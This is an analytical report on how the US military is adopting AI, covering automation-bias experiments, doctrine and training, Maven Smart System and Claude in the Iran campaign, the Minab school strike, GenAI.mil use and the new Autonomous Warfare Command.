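A soldier can misuse an advisory AI model in a single decision, either by accepting a wrong recommendation (automation bias) or by rejecting a correct one (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, report what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022 and, like the cadets, were aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person looked at ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile.

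After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that source as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. To measure mistakes, they used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

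| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of easier AI-advice rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice when given it | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, share of easier AI-advice rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer on advice from a well-tested source | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer on advice from a source still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

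The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested, while the public responded almost identically to tested and untested sources. It made little difference to the cadets whether the source was an AI or a person.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but they did not test this. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which the public gained experience with chatbots. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly. Members of the public identified 52 percent, about what they would get by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The estimates of 18.2 and 8.3 percent adjust for practice scores,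 age, sex and views of AI, so skill at the task may not be the whole explanation.

The results on algorithm aversion are much weaker. Kahn and colleagues counted it whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch, and they acknowledge that people may simply have been confident in their first answer. The totals suggest a bigger problem. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in about this many of their easier rounds, whether or not it contradicted them:

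236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

In many of the apparent rejections, therefore, the cadet probably already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The 44.4 percent is not a reliable measure of how much good advice cadets refused.

There is little evidence from other soldiers. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that US cadets were optimistic about AI in theory but cautious about how the military should use it. Survey attitudes may not predict how a tired officer responds to an AI recommendation during a battle. No comparable experiment has yet covered sergeants or experienced officers.

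Too little trust in a system can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Training that corrects one of the two errors, trusting a model too little or too much, can worsen the other. For example, an analyst and a model might disagree about 100 targets, with the model right about 70 of them. An analyst who always defers to the model would make 30 mistakes and one who always overrules it would make 70, so training that builds trust would help. If the enemy then starts using decoys and the model is right in only 20 of 100 disagreements, always deferring would cause 80 mistakes and always overruling would cause 20, so the same training would do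 harm.

The research that Kahn and colleagues review favors reducing over-trust through designs that make people check the model's output independently. A headquarters could have analysts record their own answer before they see the model's, and could include wrong advice from the model in exercises. These checks are still needed when the model improves. In earlier experiments, people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, probably because they stopped checking.

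Soldiers who trust a tool too little need evidence that it works in the conditions their unit faces, and practice in which they see it succeed where they would have failed. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that such evidence can change behavior. Before choosing a remedy, a commander needs a record of when staff and the model disagreed and which was right.

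## Doctrine, training and people

An order to keep such a record would be a small piece of doctrine. Somebody has to write it, officers have to learn it, and the headquarters has to free some of their time for it. The company that supplies the model does none of this. Units can fight with a delivered system only once they know what they will do with it and have practiced together. Armed forces can be slow to change even simple routines. The US Army began developing a new physical fitness test in 2013 and, as Steckler recounts, did not settle on a final version until June 2025.

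### The US checklist applied to a planning aid

The Pentagon uses a checklist called DOTMLPF-P to plan changes in how a force fights. The name comes from the initials of its eight headings, which run from doctrine to policy. Adopting an AI model that drafts strike plans would require changes under all eight.

US Army staffs traditionally work out a few possible plans, test each against likely enemy moves and recommend one to the commander. They stop at a few because they run out of time. An AI model could draft 50, so doctrine would have to state how many plans the staff should compare, which checks it must always run, and whether the model may discard a plan before an officer has seen it.

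Most of the work then moves from writing plans to checking them, which affects how a headquarters is organized. In a hypothetical case where the model drafts 60 strike plans an hour and an officer needs ten minutes to check each one, the headquarters needs ten officers checking plans full-time. It may already have enough officers, but they may be split among separate intelligence, operations and supply sections.

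Junior staff officers have usually learned to plan by drafting, a task the model takes over. If the force wants them to catch the model's mistakes, it has to first teach them to plan without the model. It also has to repeat part of the training when the supplier changes the model.

Materiel, or equipment, includes data storage as well as terminals and servers. A Navy technology official cited by Steckler said the service captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce, and a planning model can't learn from data the service didn't keep. Facilities have to include secure rooms with enough power and cooling. Preferably, there should also be a second site in case the enemy hits the first.

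Leaders have to learn how much to delegate. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes how a commander might authorize an autonomous system only to watch an area, or to destroy any target it finds in an area without civilians. A commander whose planning staff uses an AI model has to set similar limits on it. Using a chatbot does little to prepare leaders for this. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes a Pentagon poster that urges staff to use AI, and reports that GenAI.mil has reached 1.5 million users.

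The headquarters needs personnel who can tell whether a bad plan came from the data, the model or the instructions. Higher authorities make the policy decisions, such as whether allies may see plans based on American intelligence and who is accountable for a mistaken strike.

Different offices control different parts of this list, so a force can finish some parts and neglect others. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its main AI targeting software, the core of its effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons. But every service is still building its own control software, according to Small Wars Journal. An officer who moves from one service's headquarters to a joint one may have to learn a second system.

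### The warship captain's delay

In 2024, while US warships were fighting the Houthis, a captain postponed an AI-based update. Steckler blames the captain's uncertainty on a lack of doctrine and training. The crew would have needed to know, for instance, what to do if the software and a radar operator disagreed about an approaching object with seconds left to decide. They would also have needed to practice this before anyone fired at them.

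The Navy was willing to change other software during the same fighting. Crews used a feedback loop to make quick updates 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Navy Times (2024) reported that specialists adjusted ships' systems to look for the speeds and other characteristics of Houthi weapons. The Navy had also added training against unmanned systems before the fighting confirmed the need for it.

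Crews therefore had experts and established procedures for updating a combat system they knew. The comparison supports Steckler's explanation, although many of the 55 updates may have been small adjustments. Steckler does not say what the AI software did or how long the captain waited, so the delay may have done little harm, or even prevented an accident.

### Tanks between the wars

Armies had to work out a much larger change in doctrine after the First World War. Britain first used tanks in battle in 1916, and by the 1930s France, Britain and Germany could all build good ones. Many French tanks had thicker armor and better guns than most German tanks of 1940. But German tanks more often had radios, and the better models had room in the turret for a commander who did not also have to load and fire the gun.

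French officers concluded from the First World War that firepower decided battles and that attacks needed careful preparation. Their 1921 manual set out what became known as the methodical battle, in which infantry advanced in short steps under artillery cover and tanks kept pace with them. France therefore spread many of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. When German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan on May 13, 1940, the local French corps sent two tank battalions to counterattack, but they did not attack until the next morning, and by then German tanks were crossing too.

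Germany started without tanks because the peace treaty of 1919 banned them. That December, General Hans von Seeckt assigned several hundred officers to study the lessons of the war. The resulting manual, published in 1921–23, covered tanks and aircraft that Germany was not allowed to own. Troops practiced with dummy tanks, and from 1929 a few officers trained secretly with real ones in the Soviet Union. Germany formed its first three panzer divisions in October 1935, combining tanks with motorized infantry, artillery and engineers. The doctrine was ready long before the machines, so the timing depended on the treaty and on factory production.

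Britain experimented earlier with real machines. In 1927 it assembled a mechanized force on Salisbury Plain, but broke it up after two seasons. Money was short, the army's main job was policing the empire, and the government did not expect a major war. Britain formed its first armored division only in late 1937.

| Army | Early doctrine or trial | First mechanized or armored divisions | Position in May 1940 |
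|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Manual of 1921–23, practice with dummies | October 1935 | Ten panzer divisions, with experience from Poland |
| France | Manual of 1921 | Cavalry, 1935; tank divisions, January 1940 | Three cavalry divisions, one of them formed in February 1940, and three new tank divisions |
| Britain | Experimental force, 1927–28 | Late 1937 | One division, which arrived late and without field artillery |

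Germany took over 20 years to get from Seeckt's study to the victory of 1940, but less than five from its first panzer divisions. Defeat in 1918 had discredited the old methods, the Treaty of Versailles had left the army no old tanks it might have wanted to keep, and Hitler's rearmament paid for new ones. After the Polish campaign of September 1939, German officers criticized their own performance even though they had won. The army spent the winter retraining and converting four "light" divisions, which had too few tanks, into panzer divisions.

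A comparison within the French army suggests that preparation mattered. In May 1940, two French mechanized cavalry divisions held up two panzer divisions near Hannut in Belgium for about two days. One of the French divisions was only about three months old, but the cavalry had been working with this type of division since 1935. France had formed its first tank divisions only in January 1940, and on May 15 German tanks caught one of them refueling and largely destroyed it. However, the cavalry and tank divisions fought in different circumstances, and doctrine does not explain the whole defeat. The French command had sent its best mobile forces into the Low Countries, while the main German attack came through the Ardennes.

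### The US Army from 1973 to 1991

The US Army changed its doctrine in response to the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, in which it did not fight. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and in under three weeks the two sides lost more tanks and guns than the US Army had in Europe. American officers concluded that a war with the Soviet Union would be just as destructive and that the Army, which had spent years fighting in Vietnam, was not ready for it.

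That July the Army had created a single command for training and doctrine under General William DePuy. DePuy and a small group produced a new manual by July 1976. It emphasized firepower and winning the first battle from defensive positions. Many officers found it too defensive, and critics pointed out that the Soviets would send fresh forces behind the first wave. General Donn Starry, who had studied that problem as a corps commander in Germany, took over the training and doctrine command in 1977. His writers consulted the officers who would have to use the next manual.

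The Army published that manual in August 1982 and called the doctrine AirLand Battle. Units would strike the follow-on forces with aircraft and long-range weapons while fighting the first wave, and junior commanders would act on their own initiative within the overall plan. The Army taught the doctrine in its schools, and units practiced it at a new training center in the California desert. There they fought a resident force that imitated the Soviets, then reviewed their mistakes. New tanks, helicopters and missiles arrived during the same decade.

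In February 1991 the United States and its allies defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. This was more than 17 years after the 1973 war, and the manual had appeared almost nine years after that war. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 determined when the Army fought, and the Army may have been ready years earlier, so the full 17 years do not measure absorption time.

Several things sped up the change. The 1973 war provided vivid evidence, the Army planned against one main enemy in one main theater, a single command could rewrite the manual and the training together, and defense budgets were large in the 1980s. The victory over Iraq is weaker evidence for the doctrine than it looks, because allied aircraft had bombed the Iraqis for 38 days before the ground attack, and the 1st Marine Division broke through in Kuwait with older M60 tanks and without the Army's manual. In *The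 Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) calls AirLand Battle one of America's most successful doctrinal changes but argues that its assumptions suited only one theater and appeared more in presentations than on the battlefield.

Doctrine can be slow to change even in wartime. Steckler notes that after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the Army and Marines took several years to start serious work on a new counterinsurgency doctrine. The Army took six years to replace its 1976 manual, whereas suppliers now replace AI models within months. A manual for AI would have to focus on what stays the same between versions, such as who approves a strike and which facts an officer must check personally.

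### Training drone crews

Drone crews illustrate how much training times can vary within one technology:

| Crew | Training time reported by Steckler |
|---|---|
| US Army operators of larger drones | At least a year before real missions, and much longer to command an aircraft |
| US Army course on small drones, begun in 2025 | Three weeks, offered six times a year |
| US Marine Corps, six small-drone courses | Two to 15 days each |
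| Ukrainian pilots of first-person-view drones, steered through an onboard camera | About three months to become minimally effective in battle |

The Ukrainian figure is the time needed to reach basic competence, but the American figures are course lengths, so a three-week course doesn't mean that American crews can be trained four times faster. One analyst's rough estimate is that the pilot's skill accounts for at least 80 percent of a drone mission's success, which suggests that graduates of a short course will need plenty of practice with their units. But Steckler found that most US training areas can't support routine flying and crashing.

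Training enough people is also a problem. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and has more than 30 training centers. To train as many with six classes a year, the US Army's course would need over 8,000 students per class. The United States doesn't need as many pilots in peacetime, and units can teach their own soldiers, but it would have to expand its schools quickly in a long war. Better autonomy could eventually reduce the number of pilots needed per drone, but the military would still need maintainers, engineers and mission planners.

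### Hiring and keeping AI specialists

Armed forces have to compete with civilian employers for AI specialists, as they once did for electricians. *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the illustrative case of a fictional applicant who could start as a Pentagon data scientist at $55,000 or accept $145,000 from a mid-sized technology company. The government salary is 38 percent of the private one, about the same ratio as for electricians. The paper also cites a RAND study in which a recruiter said that one company paid its software engineers more than the legal maximum for senior civil servants.

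Higher pay would not solve the whole problem. ARI describes slow hiring and job grades based on degrees rather than skill. Each service is creating its own AI career track, but the Pentagon has no overall record of which AI specialists it employs, who leaves or why. It therefore can't easily send an Air Force specialist to an Army headquarters that needs one.

Uniformed specialists can also damage their careers by staying in AI. Steckler reports that soldiers in the Army's AI scholar program have had worse promotion results than the Army as a whole, whereas Rosen considers a path to promotion necessary for a new specialty. The Army has created careers for AI officers and robotics technicians, but the officers need graduate-level qualifications and the technicians will not serve below brigade level. A battalion would therefore have to rely on whichever soldiers happened to be good with software.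 Bringing in civilians directly as officers has not worked well either, and the head of the Army Reserve called that program a "disaster" in 2023. Steckler recommends training AI specialists on the scale the services already use for aviation and intelligence.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to deal with many of these problems at once. It is to bring the services' scattered drone efforts together under a four-star officer. It would be the 12th combatant command (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). A combatant command directs forces from all the services, while the services normally recruit, train and equip them. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", so that it could buy equipment and work directly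 with engineers as well as oversee operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also announced new job specialties for "autonomous warfighters" in each service.

The plan grew quickly. In April, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, Hegseth had promised only a "sub-unified command", which is a headquarters under an existing command. At the same time, the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million.

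A team called Project Agincourt has until October 1, 2027 to bring the Autonomous Warfare Command to initial operational capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists the first deadlines: instructions to the services on robotics careers by December 4, talks with Congress on the new powers by December 31, and a nominee for commander by January 7. The command needs legislation, although according to the memo the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money is to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

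Supporters of reorganization want more than a new headquarters. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes David Petraeus, a retired general, and Isaac Flanagan as calling autonomy a "command-design problem" that requires new concepts, doctrine and structures. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, emphasizes the software that assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of drones and keeps them out of one another's way. Small Wars Journal summarizes related proposals, including government ownership of that software and training with it from the first day.

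The failures of Replicator partly led a congressional committee to the idea of a new command. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, an official asks how the Pentagon would turn such systems into organized forces and deliver them to commanders "in a coherent way". A single command could do this by taking responsibility for manuals, courses and purchases together. The Army's training and doctrine command did so for manuals and courses in the 1970s. But the services will keep much of the work. Each will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026), so the old division of responsibilities could survive inside it.

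The closest precedent is US Special Operations Command, which Congress ordered in 1986 and the Pentagon activated in 1987 with its own budget and purchasing powers. That shows a headquarters can open within a year. But Special Operations Command took over experienced units, whereas the new command will have to help create many of its own. The new command could meet the October 2027 date with a staff and legal powers while most drone crews still had no settled way of fighting.

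### Reorganizing too early

Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works for ARI, argued nine months before the announcement that the armed forces should not yet reorganize around AI. Plummer's main example is the Army's "Pentomic" divisions of the 1950s, which had five battle groups in place of regiments so that they could spread out to survive nuclear attack. The Army rebuilt its supply system and chain of command around these groups. Nuclear weapons then proved politically unusable on the battlefield, and the Army was left with scattered command posts and less ability to fight a conventional war.

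Plummer's other cases are more recent. In the 1990s, advocates of a "revolution in military affairs" expected sensors linked to precision weapons to transform war. The weapons worked, but the Pentagon had to scrap some of the early concepts for using them. In the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning its units around Future Combat Systems, a family of networked and partly unmanned vehicles. The technology did not mature, and Plummer estimates that the canceled program cost tens of billions of dollars.

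These cases are a good reason for caution, but Plummer chose them because they failed. The German army formed its first panzer divisions when most of their tanks were light vehicles armed only with machine guns. Practicing with poor tanks helped it use better ones later. But Germany took a smaller risk than the United States did with the Pentomic Army, because it converted only a few divisions at first and kept the rest of its infantry.

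Plummer's judgment that AI is too unreliable also dates from December 2025, before US forces used it on a large scale against Iran. That campaign supports the use of AI in targeting but provides much less evidence about autonomous drones. Plummer would wait to reorganize until troops trust the tools, and meanwhile modernize the Pentagon's computer systems and run more field experiments. Supporters of the new command also want experiments now, so the two sides differ mainly on whether to build a permanent organization before seeing the results.

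The Autonomous Warfare Command is a smaller risk than the Pentomic reorganization because it adds a headquarters without converting every division. The Pentagon could still close it if the drones perform worse than expected, but that would become harder once each service had built careers, budgets and a component command around it.

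## AI models already in use: targeting and office work in the US military

Less than three months after Plummer advised waiting, the United States went to war with Iran and used AI to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign challenges the view that armed forces absorb AI slowly. It relied on the Maven Smart System, software that puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps officers choose targets and weapons. The Pentagon had worked on Maven for almost nine years but had only recently added a frontier language model.

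### From Project Maven to the war with Iran

Project Maven began because US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes its first demonstration. For it, a startup charged $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on certain objects in drone footage. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project in April 2017 and wanted troops to have the software by the end of the year.

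The team met that deadline in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. But more than half of its detections were still wrong. The troops had good reason to distrust it, so at least some of the early delay was technical.

Users also watched drone video on different programs, so they had no common way to see the detections. In 2018 the team began working with the data company Palantir and others on a shared platform, which became the Maven Smart System. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find possible targets for the Ukrainians. The corps called these targets "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was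 in the war. It passed on 70 of them on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The model, Claude, reached Maven through Palantir's software.

| Date | Event | Months since approval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work approves Project Maven | 0 |
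| End of 2017 | First use, in Somalia | 8 |
| 2018 | Work begins on a shared platform | 9–20 |
| 2020 | 18th Airborne Corps starts testing it for targeting | 33–44 |
| May 2022 | The corps regularly sends possible targets to Ukraine | 61 |
| November 2024 | Palantir and Anthropic announce that Claude will run on classified networks | 91 |
| February 28, 2026 | War with Iran begins, with Claude in use through Maven | 106 |

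Maven took about five years to go from approval to regular use in a war, and almost nine to reach the scale of the Iran campaign. Adding Claude took about 15 months, measured from the announcement to the start of that campaign. This figure is rough because staff may have been ready to use Claude well before the fighting began. It also leaves out the roughly two years between the public release of such chatbots in late 2022 and the announcement.

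Claude could be useful quickly because most of the preparation was already done. In 2024 Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, was feeding data from 179 sources into Maven. The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets in video or satellite images, and an analyst accepts or rejects each one. It then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the target, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to require eight or nine systems.

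Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. On those figures, software that removed nine-tenths of the gathering would let an analyst do about eight times as much work:

1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.097) ≈ 7.9

A language model lets users ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. It would have been much less useful without the data connections that others had spent years building.

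Staff already had access to the language models but seem to have used them little until they had a war to plan. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that these models read and write, rose by 4,425 percent during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion. If both figures describe the same peak, the earlier peak was only about 440 million.

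### What the target figures count

The most quoted figures for Maven's speed come from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. Steckler reports the official as saying that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Claude was added. Some accounts of the Iran campaign confuse processing a target with striking it.

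| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100, then 1,000, then 5,000 a day | Anonymous intelligence agency official | Targets that staff could process |
| 1,000 in the first 24 hours | US military, through press reports | Targets struck, though some reports describe targets that Claude suggested |
| More than 13,000 in 38 days | Stanley and the White House | Targets struck, though some reports call them strikes |

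The 13,000 targets average about 340 a day, or 7 percent of the 5,000 a day that staff could supposedly process. If the 5,000 figure is right, finding and preparing targets no longer limited the campaign. The limit could have been aircraft, munitions, approvals or a shortage of targets worth hitting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports a remark by Stanley that hints at munitions. He said in September that the war had revealed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory.

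The lowest figure also needs care. In Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, describes the opening attack on Iran as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. If Cooper was comparing targets, US forces hit about 500 on the first day in 2003, without Maven. That would mean they could strike far more than 100 targets in a day without it if they had enough people and time to prepare.

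Maven's clearest benefit may be that targeting needs fewer staff. The main US targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war had over 2,000 people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about 20, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. Exercises are easier than war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would let more headquarters run a large air campaign.

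### Whether faster targeting was usable military power

Maven meets several parts of the definition of usable military power. Every US combatant command uses it, it has roughly 80,000 users according to CSIS, and US forces relied on it for 38 days of fighting. Craig Jones, a British scholar of military targeting, told Fortune (2026) that the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out in that way without AI.

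There is less evidence of how Maven performs against an opponent who adapts. In Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has improved since then, but an enemy can create poor visibility deliberately. An interviewee in the same article, which covers Ukraine's drone companies, complains that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

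The campaign's military effect is also in dispute. Steckler argues that faster strikes brought no strategic success and compares counting targets to counting sorties in Vietnam, a famously poor measure of progress. A March article in Defense One (2026) similarly argues that the Pentagon put tactics before strategy and did not explain how hitting targets would achieve its war aims. These are mainly criticisms of how leaders used the capability, since a force can have a good targeting system and still fail to achieve its political aims. But the number of targets struck cannot prove that the system was effective, because it doesn't measure what Iran could no longer do afterwards.

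On the first day of the war, US missiles hit a primary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

The first reports blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials familiar with a preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in wartime, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who said the same. US records listed the building as a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited by The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but nobody read the note and the relevant systems were not connected.

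In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that added AI to the causes. According to Erfan's summary, investigators blamed outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, which did work that had once taken human analysts hours.

The accounts are compatible. The false record was a human error that predated Claude, and a slower process might have repeated it. But analysts who spent hours on each target would have had more chances to notice a school. One officer in Manson's book described approving Maven's suggestions in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", a pace that leaves little protection against trusting the system too much. If the reports are right, the Pentagon sped up targeting before it had connected all the relevant data and while it was cutting the staff who protect civilians, so it had only partly absorbed the system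 even though it was using it heavily.

An investigating officer submitted a first version of the report on the strike in April, but Central Command did not release it, according to members of Congress cited by KEYT. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither accepted blame nor published the findings, according to Associated Press (2026). Without the findings, other headquarters that use Maven cannot easily learn from the mistake.

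### Logging in to GenAI.mil and changing the work

The office portal GenAI.mil spread much faster than Maven. In December 2025, about 80,000 Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools. By June 2026 there were 1.5 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*. No major weapon program comes close to that pace, but officials and reporters have counted users in different ways:

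| Reported in 2026 | Number | Description |
|---|---|---|
| June | 1.5 million | Personnel using commercial AI tools |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
| September 23 | 1.7 million | Personnel who have used the portal |
| September 23 | About 500,000 | "Power users", who seem to use AI nearly every day |
| September 24 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |

The looseness matters because *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the June figure as 1.5 million "daily users". That description is unlikely given an estimate three months later by James Mazol, a senior research official, of half a million near-daily users. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes Mazol as saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal. That is 57 percent of personnel, while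 the near-daily users are about 17 percent.

The figure of 2 million comes from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). It conflicts with Mazol's total, which should be at least as large as the number of users in any one week. Mazol may have been quoting an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total in July.

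Even daily use is weak evidence that the work has changed. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that AI could cut the staff time needed for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another official said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report in five years. Both officials were promoting the technology, and Rogelberg notes that the quality of the work remains in doubt. The savings would also be small for such a large organization. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so if AI saved 195 hours on every one:

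1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours, or about 137 full-time jobs at 2,000 hours a year

Personnel had also built 100,000 AI agents on the portal by April, but that count does not show how many do useful work. A unit reorganizing its work around the tools would be a better sign. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that is streamlining workflows in the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps. The corps had already used Maven for years, so it may not be typical.

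Stanley drew the same distinction, saying that the most successful organizations had changed how they operate instead of automating what they already did. Commanders who once waited hours for satellite images now get them in minutes with possible targets marked, so meetings scheduled around the old wait no longer make sense.

Office use of AI grew faster than the Pentagon could add hardware. Stanley said in September that the department did not have enough computing capacity as companies put AI into everything, and wanted staff to use smaller models where these were good enough.

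### The January 2026 strategy and the waiver board

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, was meant to speed up both kinds of use. It made the target of offering models within 30 days of their release a main criterion for buying them. It also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board could therefore waive an internal rule on contracting or security approval, but not the field tests of weapons that the law requires. The Department of War justified the haste by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

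Compliance has been mixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Stanley said that special contracts and an online marketplace had cut the time to choose a supplier from months to less than ten days. But the whole process, from inviting proposals to permission to run on a network, could still take 18 months. Stanley called security authorization a "clear bottleneck" in September, eight months after the strategy had listed it as a barrier to remove. ChatGPT's long wait to join GenAI.mil also suggests that the department is not yet meeting its 30-day goal, at least for a supplier's first model. Updates to an approved model should be quicker.

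The strategy also set up seven leading projects, including one on AI agents for planning campaigns and one on new ways of fighting with and against AI. Each project was supposed to hold its first demonstration with real users within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed the July deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. Some of the work is classified, so the department's silence may not mean the projects have failed, but outsiders have little evidence of their progress.

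Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not built the testing, staff and legal capacity to replace them. Without that capacity, they expect adoption to stay within "a handful of early-adopter offices". Access has already spread further than that, given the number of people using GenAI.mil and Maven. Their prediction is more plausible for changes in how people work, because the best-documented example, the 18th Airborne Corps, is a single headquarters with a long head start. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that hurried testing could be self-defeating, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has found out how it fails.

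An earlier dispute concerned who should lead the effort. In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported directly to the department's leaders, into the research and engineering office. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, objected that the move treated AI as an experiment and would add bureaucracy. They pointed out that the independent office had built a first version of a worldwide command system in 18 months and deployed it globally six months later. Plumb had run the office, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, developed adoption-capacity theory. The Pentagon replied that the move would support a uniform "AI-first push" without adding layers of review.

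Events since then do not support the prediction of a slowdown. GenAI.mil opened four months after the move, and in March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg gave the AI office full control of the Maven Smart System and made the system a "program of record", with its own place in the budget. The department might have done all this sooner under the old arrangement, but strong support from its leaders seems to have mattered more than the office's position.

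### Dependence on private suppliers

The Pentagon's progress with AI also depends on companies that can refuse to take part. Google helped build Maven's early algorithms, but many employees protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The Maven team kept using the algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

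One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that better AI would have prevented the mistake, a claim nobody can test. Palantir had taken over as the main contractor by then, so Google's refusal did not stop Maven, though it may have delayed parts of it. Google has since dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance and is one of the eight suppliers on the classified networks.

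Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was potentially more disruptive because Claude was the only frontier model on those networks. Hegseth's strategy called for contracts that allowed "any lawful use" and for models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications. But Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

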